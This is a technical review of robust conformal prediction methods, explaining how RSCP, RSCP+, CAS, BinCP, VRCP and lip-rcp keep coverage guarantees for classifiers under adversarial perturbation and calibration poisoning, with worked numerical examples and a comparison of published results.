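# Trade-offs Among Robust Conformal Prediction Methods

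## Conformal prediction, attacks on it, and the criteria compared

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance. An image classifier normally returns one label, perhaps with an unverified confidence score. With conformal prediction, it might return "dog or cat" for an unclear picture and "dog" for a clear one, and over many pictures the sets would miss the true label at most, say, one time in ten. The guarantee holds however bad the model is and whatever distribution the data follow, provided that new inputs resemble the earlier ones in a precise sense. An adversary who alters the inputs can violate this condition. Robust conformal methods keep the guarantee as long as the alterations stay within a stated size. Researchers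 have proposed about ten of these methods since 2022, and to gain robustness each one takes more computing time, produces larger sets, restricts the model or weakens the guarantee.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe split conformal prediction as the most widely used version. It starts from a trained model and n labelled examples that the model never saw in training, the calibration set. The user chooses a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits input x badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y. The procedure computes this score for every calibration example with its true label, sorts the n scores in ascending order, and takes the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold q. Here α is the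 error rate the user accepts, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a new input x, the procedure scores every possible label and returns those that pass:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

Take a classifier with ten classes, n = 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1. The rank is ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈900.9⌉ = 901. Suppose the 901st score in the sorted list is 0.82. A label enters the set if the model assigns it a probability of at least 0.18. For a new image, the model assigns 0.54 to dog, 0.22 to cat, 0.15 to deer, and spreads the remaining 0.09 over the other seven classes. The scores of the first three are 0.46, 0.78 and 0.85, so the set is {dog, cat}.

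The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables as exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. This is a weaker condition than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution, because it also holds for draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent.

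If the 1,000 calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, so are their 1,001 scores, because one fixed function produces them all. The score of the test example's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, and it is at most q exactly when its rank is 901 or lower. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is therefore 901/1,001, or about 90.01%. Ties between scores can only raise it. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the general form b/(n+1), where b is the rank of the threshold. The rank formula uses n+1 because a threshold at rank 900 would give coverage of 900/1,001, or 89.91%, just short of 90%.

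This probability is an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets. A method may cover easy images 99% of the time and hard ones 70% of the time and still meet the target. Coverage on later data also varies from one calibration set to another. With 1,000 independent calibration examples and no ties, it has a standard deviation of just under one percentage point around 90%, so a result of 89.5% on a single split does not contradict the guarantee.

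The coverage guarantee also does not ensure that the sets are informative. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the case where the scores are pure random noise. The sets then contain a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. With ten classes and α = 0.1, each image's set contains about nine labels.

### What an attacker can change

An evasion attack perturbs the test input to make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer, or to make a conformal predictor exclude the true label from its set. To exclude the true label, the attacker has to push that label's score above q. If the image in the example really shows a cat, raising the cat label's score from its clean value of 0.78 to 0.83 is enough.

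Such a perturbation breaks exchangeability because it changes only the test example. The calibration examples stay clean, so swapping one of them with the test example would change the joint distribution. The test score is no longer equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, because the attacker pushes it towards the top.

Attacks can push coverage far below its target. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated on clean images and then attacked the test images with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the model's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The target was 90%, but with the one-minus-probability score, average coverage fell to 27.27% on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), 29.24% on CIFAR-100 (the same format with a hundred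 classes) and 38.02% on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). These are averages over 50 random splits into calibration and test data, so chance does not explain the drop. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that coverage also fails for scores computed on noisy copies of the input, if the prediction sets are not adjusted for the attack.

The attacker needs a limit, since one who may replace the whole image can do anything. The limit is usually a radius r in a stated norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the numbers in the input, the ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single change. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With an ℓ2 radius of 0.125, which Gendler and colleagues used on both CIFAR data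 sets, an attacker can change one number by 0.125, or all of them at once by about 0.002 each. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.125, the attacker can change every number by 0.125, which amounts to an ℓ2 length of almost 7. A radius is therefore of little use without its norm. For binary data such as graphs, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) limits the numbers of bits that the attacker may add and delete.

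A poisoning attack changes the data from which the defender builds the predictor. In the threat model of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the attacker may alter at most k of the n calibration examples, either by moving their features within a radius or by flipping their labels. The attacker aims to lower q. Suppose the attacker moves 50 of the 99 calibration scores above the threshold to the bottom of the list. The score previously at rank 851 is now at rank 901, and coverage on clean test inputs drops to 851/1,001, about 85%.

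The conformal guarantee holds for any model, so if an attacker poisons only the training data, calibrating on clean data still gives correct coverage, though the ruined model produces large prediction sets. An attacker who poisons both the training and calibration data is harder to handle, and RPS (reliable prediction sets) addresses that case.

For evasion, the property that a defender wants is robust coverage. Write X for the clean test input, X̃ for the input that arrives and Y for the true label. A method has robust coverage at radius r if

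P[ Y ∈ C(X̃) ] ≥ 1 − α whenever ‖X̃ − X‖ ≤ r,

whatever algorithm the attacker runs. The definition lets the attacker perturb every test input. It promises nothing beyond r, and Gendler and colleagues warn that their sets may lose the right coverage if the true bound on the attack differs from the assumed one.

### Two ways to restore the guarantee

The defender sees X̃ but not X, so most robust methods prove a bound on how far the score can move within the radius. They obtain this bound from noisy copies of the input, from a program that analyses the network, or from a known limit on how fast the network's output can change. They then nearly always use one of two arguments. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) proves both.

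The first leaves calibration alone and works at inference. Let L(x, y) be a proven lower bound on the score of label y over all inputs within r of x. The defender computes q from clean calibration data as usual and returns

C(X̃) = { y : L(X̃, y) ≤ q }.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Distance is symmetric, so if X̃ lies within r of X, then X lies within r of X̃.
2. The clean input is therefore one of the inputs over which the bound holds, and L(X̃, Y) ≤ s(X, Y).
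3. The clean score s(X, Y) is at most q with probability at least 1 − α, by the ordinary ranking argument. Whenever it is, L(X̃, Y) is at most q as well, and the true label enters the set.

In other words, the robust set for any permitted perturbation of an input contains the entire ordinary set for the clean input. Zargarbashi and colleagues state the result in this form, but their scores measure agreement between input and label, so the signs are reversed and they use an upper bound in place of the lower bound used here.

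The second form computes bounds during calibration instead of at inference. For each calibration example (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), the defender computes a proven upper bound on the score of Yᵢ over all inputs within r of Xᵢ. The upper bound at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ becomes a higher threshold, q⁺. At inference, the defender scores the received input as usual and returns every label with s(X̃, y) ≤ q⁺.

To see why this works, let Uᵢ be the exact worst-case score of example i, which is the highest score its true label can reach within the radius. The test example's worst-case score is defined the same way.

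1. One fixed rule turns each example into its worst-case score, so the n+1 values are exchangeable whenever the clean examples are.
2. The ranking argument applies to them unchanged: the test example's worst-case score is at most the value at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ among U₁ to Uₙ, with probability at least 1 − α.
3. The score of the true label at the received input cannot exceed the test example's worst case. The computed bounds are at least as large as the exact values U₁ to Uₙ, so q⁺ is at least as large as the threshold in step 2. Both inequalities point the same way, and the true label enters the set.

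The defender in effect attacks every calibration example as strongly as the attacker could attack the test example, which restores the symmetry between calibration and test examples that the attack had broken. Neither proof depends on what the attacker knows, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model, the calibration set and the threshold, provided the bounds are correct.

The two forms are equivalent when the score can move by at most the same amount M for every input. Subtracting M from every test score and adding M to every calibration score both amount to comparing the received score with q + M. Gendler and colleagues first proved robust coverage for this version, and Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) write the adjusted threshold the same way in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*. With M = 0.05 in the running example, labels with scores up to 0.87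 pass, so the cat label on the attacked image, at 0.83, now stays in the set. On the clean image, however, deer (0.85) also enters, and the set grows from two labels to three. If the bounds differ between inputs, the two forms generally give different sets, because the first enlarges the set most where the model is least stable, while the second raises a single threshold for all inputs.

Both proofs hold whenever the bounds are true, even if they are loose. If M is 0.2 in the example, the threshold becomes 1.02. No score can exceed 1, so the method returns all ten labels for every image. Such sets contain the true label under any attack at any radius but carry no information, so coverage alone cannot rank robust methods. Jeary and colleagues call these sets trivial, and they do occur in practice. In an ImageNet experiment by Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal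 Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, the method CAS returned all 1,000 labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.02 and reached 100% coverage. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, treat measured coverage as a sanity check, since theory already guarantees it, and name average set size as the other quantity of interest.

### The published comparison

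Massena and colleagues compare seven methods on six criteria. The methods need a brief introduction first.

- RSCP, from Gendler and colleagues, averages the score over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how fast the average can change.
- RSCP+, from Yan, Romano and Weng, corrects RSCP for the error of estimating that average from a finite number of copies. It has two optional additions: PTT, which transforms the scores after training, and RCT, which changes the training itself.
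- CAS, from Zargarbashi and colleagues, also uses noisy copies but draws on the whole distribution of their scores.
- VRCP, from Jeary and colleagues, uses a verifier, a program that computes proven bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. VRCP-I runs it at inference and VRCP-C at calibration, matching the two forms above.
- lip-rcp is the method of Massena and colleagues themselves. It uses a network built so that its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change of input, is known.
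- aPRCP guarantees coverage for perturbations from an assumed distribution.

Their table reads as follows, with "yes" and "no" in place of ticks and crosses.

| Method | Certifiable | Fast calibration | Fast test | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | Poisoning | Number of hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aPRCP | no | no | yes | no | no | 2 |
| RSCP | no | no | no | yes | no | 3 |
| RSCP+ (PTT/RCT) | yes | no | no | yes | no | 4 (6) |
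| CAS | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| VRCP-I | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| VRCP-C | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| lip-rcp | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 2 |

A method is "certifiable" if a proof of worst-case robust coverage applies to it as it is run in practice. RSCP is not certifiable. Gendler and colleagues proved a theorem for it, but the theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise, and the program estimates that average without correcting for the error. According to the caption, aPRCP is also not certifiable without assumptions on the adversarial distribution.

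The two speed columns show whether a method computes scores nearly as fast as ordinary conformal prediction, for the calibration set and for each test input. A "no" means the method has to score many noisy copies of each input or run the verifier. VRCP-I and VRCP-C differ in these columns because the proof for VRCP-I uses the slow-to-compute bound at inference, while the proof for VRCP-C uses it at calibration.

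The fourth criterion is whether the method handles ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations as well as ℓ2. This column lists "yes" for RSCP, but Gendler and colleagues state their guarantee for ℓ2 noise and leave other norms to future work. Jeary and colleagues also describe the earlier smoothing methods as limited to ℓ2. The "yes" does not describe the published method, though it may reflect what one could build with a different kind of noise.

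"Poisoning" means altering the calibration data. CAS defends against both changed features and flipped labels. For lip-rcp, Massena and colleagues devised their own defence against changed features, but for flipped labels they use the one Zargarbashi and colleagues developed for CAS.

The last column gives the number of settings a user has to choose, such as the amount of noise or the number of copies. The figure in brackets for RSCP+ applies when the user adds PTT or RCT. These counts are somewhat uncertain, because the appendix of the same paper lists the settings by name and includes one fewer than the table for aPRCP, RSCP and plain RSCP+.

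This table comes from the paper that introduced lip-rcp, and lip-rcp does best in it, meeting four of the five yes-or-no criteria, while CAS and both versions of VRCP each meet three. Lip-rcp is also the only method with a "yes" in both speed columns. This doesn't make the entries wrong, but the choice of columns affects the comparison. The table has no column for whether a method accepts an existing classifier, and lip-rcp would do badly on that criterion, since the paper concedes that it is less model-agnostic than its competitors. The table also omits set size, although the paper measures it elsewhere and claims the smallest sets for lip-rcp.

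The table also omits three relevant methods. BinCP (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses fewer noisy copies than CAS; Massena and colleagues mention it as independent work but give it no row. RCP1 (*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*) needs only one noisy copy per input and bounds coverage directly instead of bounding each score. Without RPS, the poisoning column has no entry for a method that also protects against corrupted training data.

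## How RSCP, RSCP+, CAS and BinCP bound scores with random noise

Both proofs of robust coverage need a limit on how much an attacker can change the score. An ordinary neural network provides no useful limit, but randomized smoothing creates one by averaging the score over many noisy copies of the input. Two nearby inputs produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averages must be close even if the network is erratic. RSCP, RSCP+, CAS and BinCP all rely on this fact, but they differ in what they average and in how they account for the error of estimating that average from a finite number of copies.

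### RSCP: a score that moves slowly

RSCP uses Gaussian noise, which means adding an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. Write m(x, y) for the smoothed score, the average of the nonconformity score over all possible noise δ:

m(x, y) = E[ s(x + δ, y) ]

RSCP calibrates on Φ⁻¹(m(x, y)). Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(−0.524) = 0.30, so Φ⁻¹(0.30) = −0.524. Because Φ⁻¹ is defined only for numbers between 0 and 1, the base score s must lie in that range, as one minus the model's probability does.

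Gendler and colleagues use the key result from earlier work on smoothed classifiers: if the input moves by at most r in the ℓ2 norm, Φ⁻¹(m) moves by at most r/σ. For example, a label might have a smoothed score of 0.30 at the received image, with a radius of r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

1. The noisy copies of the received image form a Gaussian cloud around it. The noisy copies of the clean image form an identical cloud, whose centre is at most 0.25 away, or half a standard deviation.
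2. The defender treats s as an unknown function that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.30 over the first cloud. Its average over the second cloud cannot be lower than the lowest that any such function could reach.
3. The function that reaches this minimum puts all its value where the second cloud is thinnest compared with the first. It equals 1 beyond a flat boundary on the side facing away from the clean image, and 0 everywhere else.
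4. To average 0.30 over the first cloud, the boundary must lie 0.524 standard deviations from the first centre. It then lies 1.024 standard deviations from the second centre, and a normal distribution has 15.3% of its mass beyond that point.

So the clean image's smoothed score for this label is at least 0.153. In general,

m(x, y) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(m(x̃, y)) − r/σ ),

and a plus sign in place of the minus gives the upper bound. Only the ratio r/σ matters. The bound is the same for a small image and a large one, and for any network. On the Φ⁻¹ scale the possible shift is also the same for every input, so RSCP simply adds r/σ to the ordinary threshold.

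More noise makes r/σ smaller, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which enlarges the prediction sets. On CIFAR-100 with r = 0.125, Gendler and colleagues got the smallest sets near σ = 0.25, and they suggest σ = 2r as a rule of thumb. They trained their classifiers on noisy images with the same σ, because classifiers that were inaccurate on noisy images often gave large, uninformative sets.

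Smoothing raises coverage under attack even if the defender doesn't adjust the threshold. With an ordinary threshold, the smoothed one-minus-probability score had coverage under attack of 86.78% on CIFAR-10, 87.10% on CIFAR-100 and 88.12% on ImageNet, compared with between 27% and 38% for the plain score. Some of this gain must come from the noise-trained classifiers, which the plain version did not use. The true worst case may also be lower, since Gendler and colleagues think a better attack on smoothed scores could push coverage closer to their proven minimum.

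### The gap in RSCP's guarantee

The r/σ limit holds for the exact average, but in practice RSCP estimates that average from a finite number of noisy copies (256 for CIFAR images and 64 for ImageNet). Even for the same unattacked image, two estimates will differ if they use different noise. The coverage proof requires the received image's score to be within r/σ of the clean image's score, but the estimated scores may be further apart than that.

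The gap does not show up in measurements. Gendler and colleagues found coverage slightly above 90% under attack, and using more than 256 copies changed neither coverage nor set size by much. They left bounding the estimation error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng argue that the guarantee is invalid as run, but agree that RSCP works well empirically. The guarantee also holds in the limit of infinitely many copies. But a certificate is meant to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, so its proof has to account for the estimation error.

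One repair is to bound the error of every calibration score. Yan, Romano and Weng argue against it because the threshold depends on all the calibration scores, so all the bounds have to hold at once. With 10,000 calibration examples and 99.9% confidence in each bound, they calculate a joint confidence of 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.0045%. The arithmetic is right, but restoring high joint confidence requires only moderately wider margins, because the usual error margins grow with the square root of the logarithm of the inverse error probability. If the 10,000 examples share a total error probability of 0.001, each gets one in ten million, and its margin is about 1.5 times as wide as for a single example at 0.001. CAS and BinCP both use this repair.

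### RSCP+: a margin for the estimation error

RSCP+ uses the estimate itself as the score. This estimate, m̂(x, y), is the average over the n_mc copies that the program draws. Conformal prediction allows random scores as long as the calibration and test scores are generated in the same way, so on clean data the ranking argument holds for m̂ without any correction. RSCP+ must still relate the estimate for the clean test image to the estimate for the received one, which *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* does through the exact averages.

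1. For the clean image, the exact average is at most m̂(X, Y) + b, with probability at least 1 − β.
2. Moving from the clean to the received image raises Φ⁻¹ of the exact average by at most r/σ.
3. For the received image, the exact average is at least m̂(X̃, Y) − b, again with probability at least 1 − β.

The margin b comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value:

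b = √( ln(1/β) / (2 n_mc) )

The estimate for the clean image appears only in the proof. The estimate for the received image requires noise that is independent of the attack, so the defender has to draw the noise after the image arrives, in a way the attacker cannot predict.

RSCP+ returns every label y for which

m̂(X̃, y) − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ ).

The two margins can each fail with probability β, so RSCP+ reserves 2β of the permitted error α for them and calibrates q for coverage of 1 − α + 2β. In the experiments, β was 0.001 and the target coverage was 90%, so q was calibrated for 90.2%. With 1,000 calibration examples, this moves the threshold only from rank 901 to rank 903.

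The margins themselves loosen the bound much more. The table uses the same label as before, with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, but 0.30 is now an estimate. The third column subtracts b from 0.30 and then applies the smoothing bound. The fourth subtracts b once more, which RSCP+ requires because its threshold also comes from estimates.

| Noisy copies | Margin b (β = 0.001) | Lower bound, one margin | Lower bound, both margins |
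|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.044 | below 0 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.081 | below 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.115 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| exact average | 0 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

A label enters the set when its lower bound is at most the threshold. If the threshold is 0.10, the exact bound of 0.153 excludes the label, as do both bounds for 10,000 copies. With 100 copies, the bound drops to 0.044 and the label enters, although neither the image nor the model has changed. Subtracting the second margin makes the bound negative, so the label would enter at any threshold. The set is still valid, but it contains a label that more copies would have excluded.

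An estimated score cannot exceed 1, so when the right-hand side of the RSCP+ condition reaches 1 − b, every label passes and the set is trivial. Yan, Romano and Weng used 256 copies and r/σ = 0.5 on all three image data sets. With those settings, any threshold above about 0.64 lets in every label. With 10,000 copies, the figure would be about 0.92. Their base score was either one minus the probability of label y or APS, which adds the probabilities of all labels the model ranks above y to a random fraction of y's own probability. With either score, plain RSCP+ returned every label on all three data sets (10 on CIFAR-10, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet). Its guarantee was therefore correct but had no practical use, at least with 256 copies.

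### PTT and RCT: making the sets useful again

Post-training transformation (PTT) reduces the density of scores near the threshold so that raising the threshold enlarges the sets less. If the threshold rises by a small amount M, coverage rises by roughly M times the density of true-label scores near the threshold. When many scores are near the threshold, even a small rise adds many labels to the sets.

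The transformation can be applied to the base score before the averaging, because the smoothing bound works for any score between 0 and 1. Applying it to the smoothed score would invalidate the r/σ limit. If the transformation never reverses the order of two scores, ordinary conformal prediction on the base score gives the same sets as before.

PTT has two steps. The first replaces a score with its rank among the scores of 500 further labelled examples, divided by 500, so that true-label scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second feeds this rank u into an S-shaped function:

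1 / (1 + e^(−(u − 0.9)/T)), with T = 1/400

A rank of 0.89 becomes 0.018, a rank of 0.90 becomes 0.5, and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.982. Nearly all scores end up close to 0 or 1, and few remain near 0.5, where the threshold for 90% coverage now lies. PTT thus almost replaces each score with a yes-or-no value for whether it is above the 90th percentile, a replacement that BinCP later made in full.

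On CIFAR-10, PTT barely changed the size of sets built without the robustness adjustment, as intended. For uncorrected RSCP, the adjustment raised the average set size from 1.482 to 2.108 labels without PTT and from 1.468 to 1.779 with it, so PTT halved the increase. PTT had a larger effect on RSCP+, which had returned every label. With the one-minus-probability score, the average set size fell from 10 labels to 2.294 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26.06 on CIFAR-100. The 500 extra examples do not explain this reduction, because RSCP+ without PTT still returned every label when it received them as additional calibration data.

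With PTT, more copies gave smaller sets on CIFAR-10. The average size was 2.294 with 256 copies, 1.954 with 1,024 and 1.816 with 4,096. PTT without the correction gave an average of 1.779, so with enough copies the correction adds little to the set size.

On ImageNet with the one-minus-probability score, PTT still returned all 1,000 labels, an exception to the consistent improvement over the baseline that Yan, Romano and Weng report. The sets shrank to 59.12 labels only when the researchers also replaced one of the two Hoeffding margins with one from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which is narrower when the noisy scores vary little. For 256 copies with identical scores, the Bernstein margin is 0.07 and the Hoeffding margin is 0.116. A threshold between about 0.64 and 0.72 would be enough to explain the abrupt change, because in that range the wider margin includes every label and the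 narrower one does not. The defender can compute the Bernstein margin only for the received image, because it requires the variance of the noisy scores. The clean test image, which the defender does not have, still needs the Hoeffding margin.

Robust conformal training (RCT) splits each training batch into a small calibration set and a small test set and runs RSCP on them, including the noise and the raised threshold. Sorting scores and deciding whether to include a label are abrupt operations that give no useful gradient, so RCT uses smooth substitutes for both. The loss penalises sets that omit the true label or are too large. On CIFAR-100, adding RCT to PTT reduced the average set size from 26.06 to 18.30 labels with the one-minus-probability score and from 21.96 to 20.01 with APS. On CIFAR-10, it made no difference with the one-minus-probability score and slightly enlarged the sets with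 APS, from 2.685 to 2.824. Most of the reduction in set size comes from PTT, which needs no retraining.

### CAS: using the whole distribution of noisy scores

RSCP and RSCP+ use only the average of the noisy scores, so their bounds must hold for the worst-case function with that average. In the example, that function equals 1 on 30% of the copies and 0 on the rest. Real scores are usually less extreme. If all noisy copies of the received image scored between 0.25 and 0.35, the average for the clean image could not be below 0.25, but the bound would still be 0.153. Zargarbashi and colleagues list this loss of information among the limitations of RSCP. Their method is called CAS, short for CDF-aware sets. The CDF, or cumulative distribution function, gives the share of scores at or below each value.

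CAS divides the range of the score with a series of cut-offs and, for nonconformity scores, uses the share of noisy copies above each one. This share is an average over copies, each counted as 1 if its score exceeds the cut-off and 0 otherwise, so the smoothing bound applies to it. The defender shifts each share by r/σ, multiplies it by the gap to the previous cut-off and adds up the results to get a lower bound on the smoothed score of the clean image.

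Suppose the noisy scores of the label in the example lie symmetrically around 0.30, as in this table, with r/σ = 0.5 as before.

| Cut-off | Share of copies above it | Lowest possible share for the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.874 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.634 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.309 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

The shares in the last column add up to 1.923. Multiplying this by the gap of 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.192, compared with 0.153 from the average alone. At a threshold of 0.17, CAS would exclude the label and RSCP would include it. Finer cut-offs would raise the bound to about 0.24. These scores roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, and an attacker who can shift the cloud by half a standard deviation can lower the average score by about 0.06.

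The cut-offs must be closely spaced, though. A single cut-off at 0.5 would give a bound of 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.008, far below the bound from the average. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that using both the average and the distribution would give a provably at least as tight bound, but they use only the distribution, which they found tighter in practice. In their experiments without finite-sample correction, CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius, and the advantage grew with the radius.

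CAS applies a different correction from RSCP+. It computes its bounds on the calibration examples, which the defender holds in clean form, so it can correct quantities it has estimated. For each calibration example, it uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of the whole estimated distribution at once. For the received test image, it uses a Bernstein margin. The probability that any of these bounds fails is at most η, which CAS subtracts from α. It divides half of η equally among the calibration examples and the other half equally among the labels of the test image.

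Dividing by the number of labels seems more cautious than necessary, because coverage depends only on the true label. The proof of RSCP+ accordingly bounds the score of a single label. With 1,000 classes, the division makes the margins noticeably wider, although the number of classes affects them only through a logarithm.

On CIFAR-10, with the correction and 10,000 copies, RSCP's sets grew to almost all ten labels at large radii, while CAS's sets stayed small. For ImageNet and a citation network, Zargarbashi and colleagues reported evasion results only without the correction, as Zargarbashi and coauthor Bojchevski later acknowledged. The guarantee for those sets holds only in the limit of infinitely many copies, as with RSCP.

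### BinCP: one yes-or-no answer per noisy copy

CAS estimates a whole distribution and then turns it back into an average. BinCP skips the second step and needs only one point of the distribution. It uses a single cut-off t and records for each noisy copy whether the score is at most t. The quantity that matters for a label is the share of copies that pass:

a(x, y) = P[ s(x + δ, y) ≤ t ]

To find t, the defender first fixes a share p, for which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski chose 0.6 on images. For each calibration example, the defender then computes the 60th percentile of the noisy scores, which is the smallest cut-off that at least 60% of the noisy copies score at or below. This quantile score serves as the new nonconformity score, and the defender sets t to the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n quantile scores. A label enters the ordinary set if at least 60% of its noisy copies score at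 most t. Because this is split conformal prediction with a different score, the ordinary coverage guarantee applies. The defender can also fix t and calibrate p. If the noisy scores have a continuous distribution without gaps, both methods give the same p and t.

To make the set robust, BinCP lowers the required share. With r/σ = 0.5, an attacker who starts from a share of 0.6 can reduce it at most to

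Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5 ) = 0.403,

so the robust set contains every label for which at least 40.3% of the noisy copies pass. In the table above, half of the copies score 0.3 or less. If calibration gave t = 0.3, this label would miss the ordinary set, which demands 60%, and enter the robust one.

RSCP's smoothing bound was loose because it had to hold even for a function that takes only the values 0 and 1. BinCP's function does take only those values, so its average determines its whole distribution. The simple bound therefore loses no information that CAS would use.

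The bound depends only on p and r/σ, so 0.403 applies to every image and label. The defender needs to bound only the calibration share at the right rank. Bounding every calibration share and then choosing the one at that rank would give the same result, because the bound always rises with the share and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Comparing upper bounds on the test image's shares with 0.6 also gives the same set, since the shifts of +r/σ and −r/σ cancel. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove this for Gaussian noise and two other kinds.

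The BinCP abstract contrasts its single certificate with earlier methods that certify each calibration or test point. This contrast holds for CAS, whose bound depends on the noisy scores of each example, but less so for RSCP, which also needs only one adjustment, adding r/σ to the threshold. BinCP is similarly simple, but its bound is tighter than RSCP's.

BinCP also allows unbounded base scores. RSCP and RSCP+ need scores between 0 and 1, both for Φ⁻¹ and for the Hoeffding margin, and CAS needs a bounded range to turn a distribution into an average. BinCP uses only the result of comparing the score with t, which is always 0 or 1, so it can work with a network's logits, the unbounded numbers that the network produces before converting them into probabilities. On CIFAR-10, however, scores based on the probability gave the smallest sets at every radius.

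BinCP's larger advantage is its correction for a finite number of copies. The number of copies that pass follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson interval gives an exact confidence limit. BinCP uses a lower limit for calibration and an upper limit for the test image's shares, and it divides the permitted error among all calibration examples and classes, much as CAS does.

The Clopper–Pearson limit improves on Hoeffding's most for labels that clearly do not fit. If none of 100 noisy copies passes, then at a permitted error of 0.001 the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the true share is 6.7%, and Hoeffding's is 18.6%. The two limits differ much less for shares near one half, and the difference there shrinks further as the permitted error gets smaller. In a simulation with one typical score distribution, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that the Clopper–Pearson limit was looser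 than Hoeffding's in less than 25% of cases, even at the least favourable cut-off.

The ImageNet experiments suggest that this correction explains most of BinCP's lead over CAS. The two methods gave similar set sizes without the correction, but with it, CAS returned all 1,000 labels at a 90% target and 2,000 copies, while BinCP's sets stayed close to their uncorrected size. On CIFAR-10, BinCP kept its sets small with about 150 copies.

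## How VRCP and lip-rcp bound scores from the network itself

Smoothing methods use only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, so their bounds must hold for the worst function that could have produced those outputs. The defender usually has the network's weights too, and VRCP and lip-rcp use them to bound how far a score can move within the radius, without adding noise. VRCP runs a verifier on each input separately. Lip-rcp uses a network whose outputs cannot change quickly anywhere, so a single number bounds the change in score for all inputs.

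### How a verifier limits a network's outputs

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies an activation function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The simplest verifiers track the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take while the input varies within the radius. Take a tiny network with one input x, which arrives with the value 1, and a radius of 2, so that x lies between −1 and 3. The network computes

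h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 2), output = h₂ − 2h₁.

Here h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 1 and 5, so the output must lie between 1 − 6 = −5 and 5 − 0 = 5. Its true range is only −1 to 2. The calculation is loose because it combines the lowest h₂, which occurs at x = −1, with the highest h₁, which occurs at x = 3.

CROWN, a verifier introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), avoids much of this error by tracking how each number depends on the input.

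1. CROWN finds the range of each weighted sum. If the range is entirely positive, ReLU changes nothing, and if it is entirely negative, ReLU gives zero. In the example x + 2 is always positive, so h₂ = x + 2 exactly.
2. If the range includes both signs, CROWN encloses ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through zero with slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller gap. This puts h₁ between x and 0.75(x + 1).
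3. CROWN substitutes these lines into the next layer and works back to the input, choosing for each weight the line that keeps the bound valid. The output is at most (x + 2) − 2x = 2 − x and at least (x + 2) − 1.5(x + 1) = 0.5 − 0.5x.
4. Between −1 and 3, the first expression is at most 3 and the second is at least −1.

The limits are now −1 and 3, close to the true range. With many inputs, step 4 computes the value at the centre of the region, plus or minus r times the length of the coefficient vector. The norm used to measure that length depends on the attacker's norm, so CROWN can handle ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

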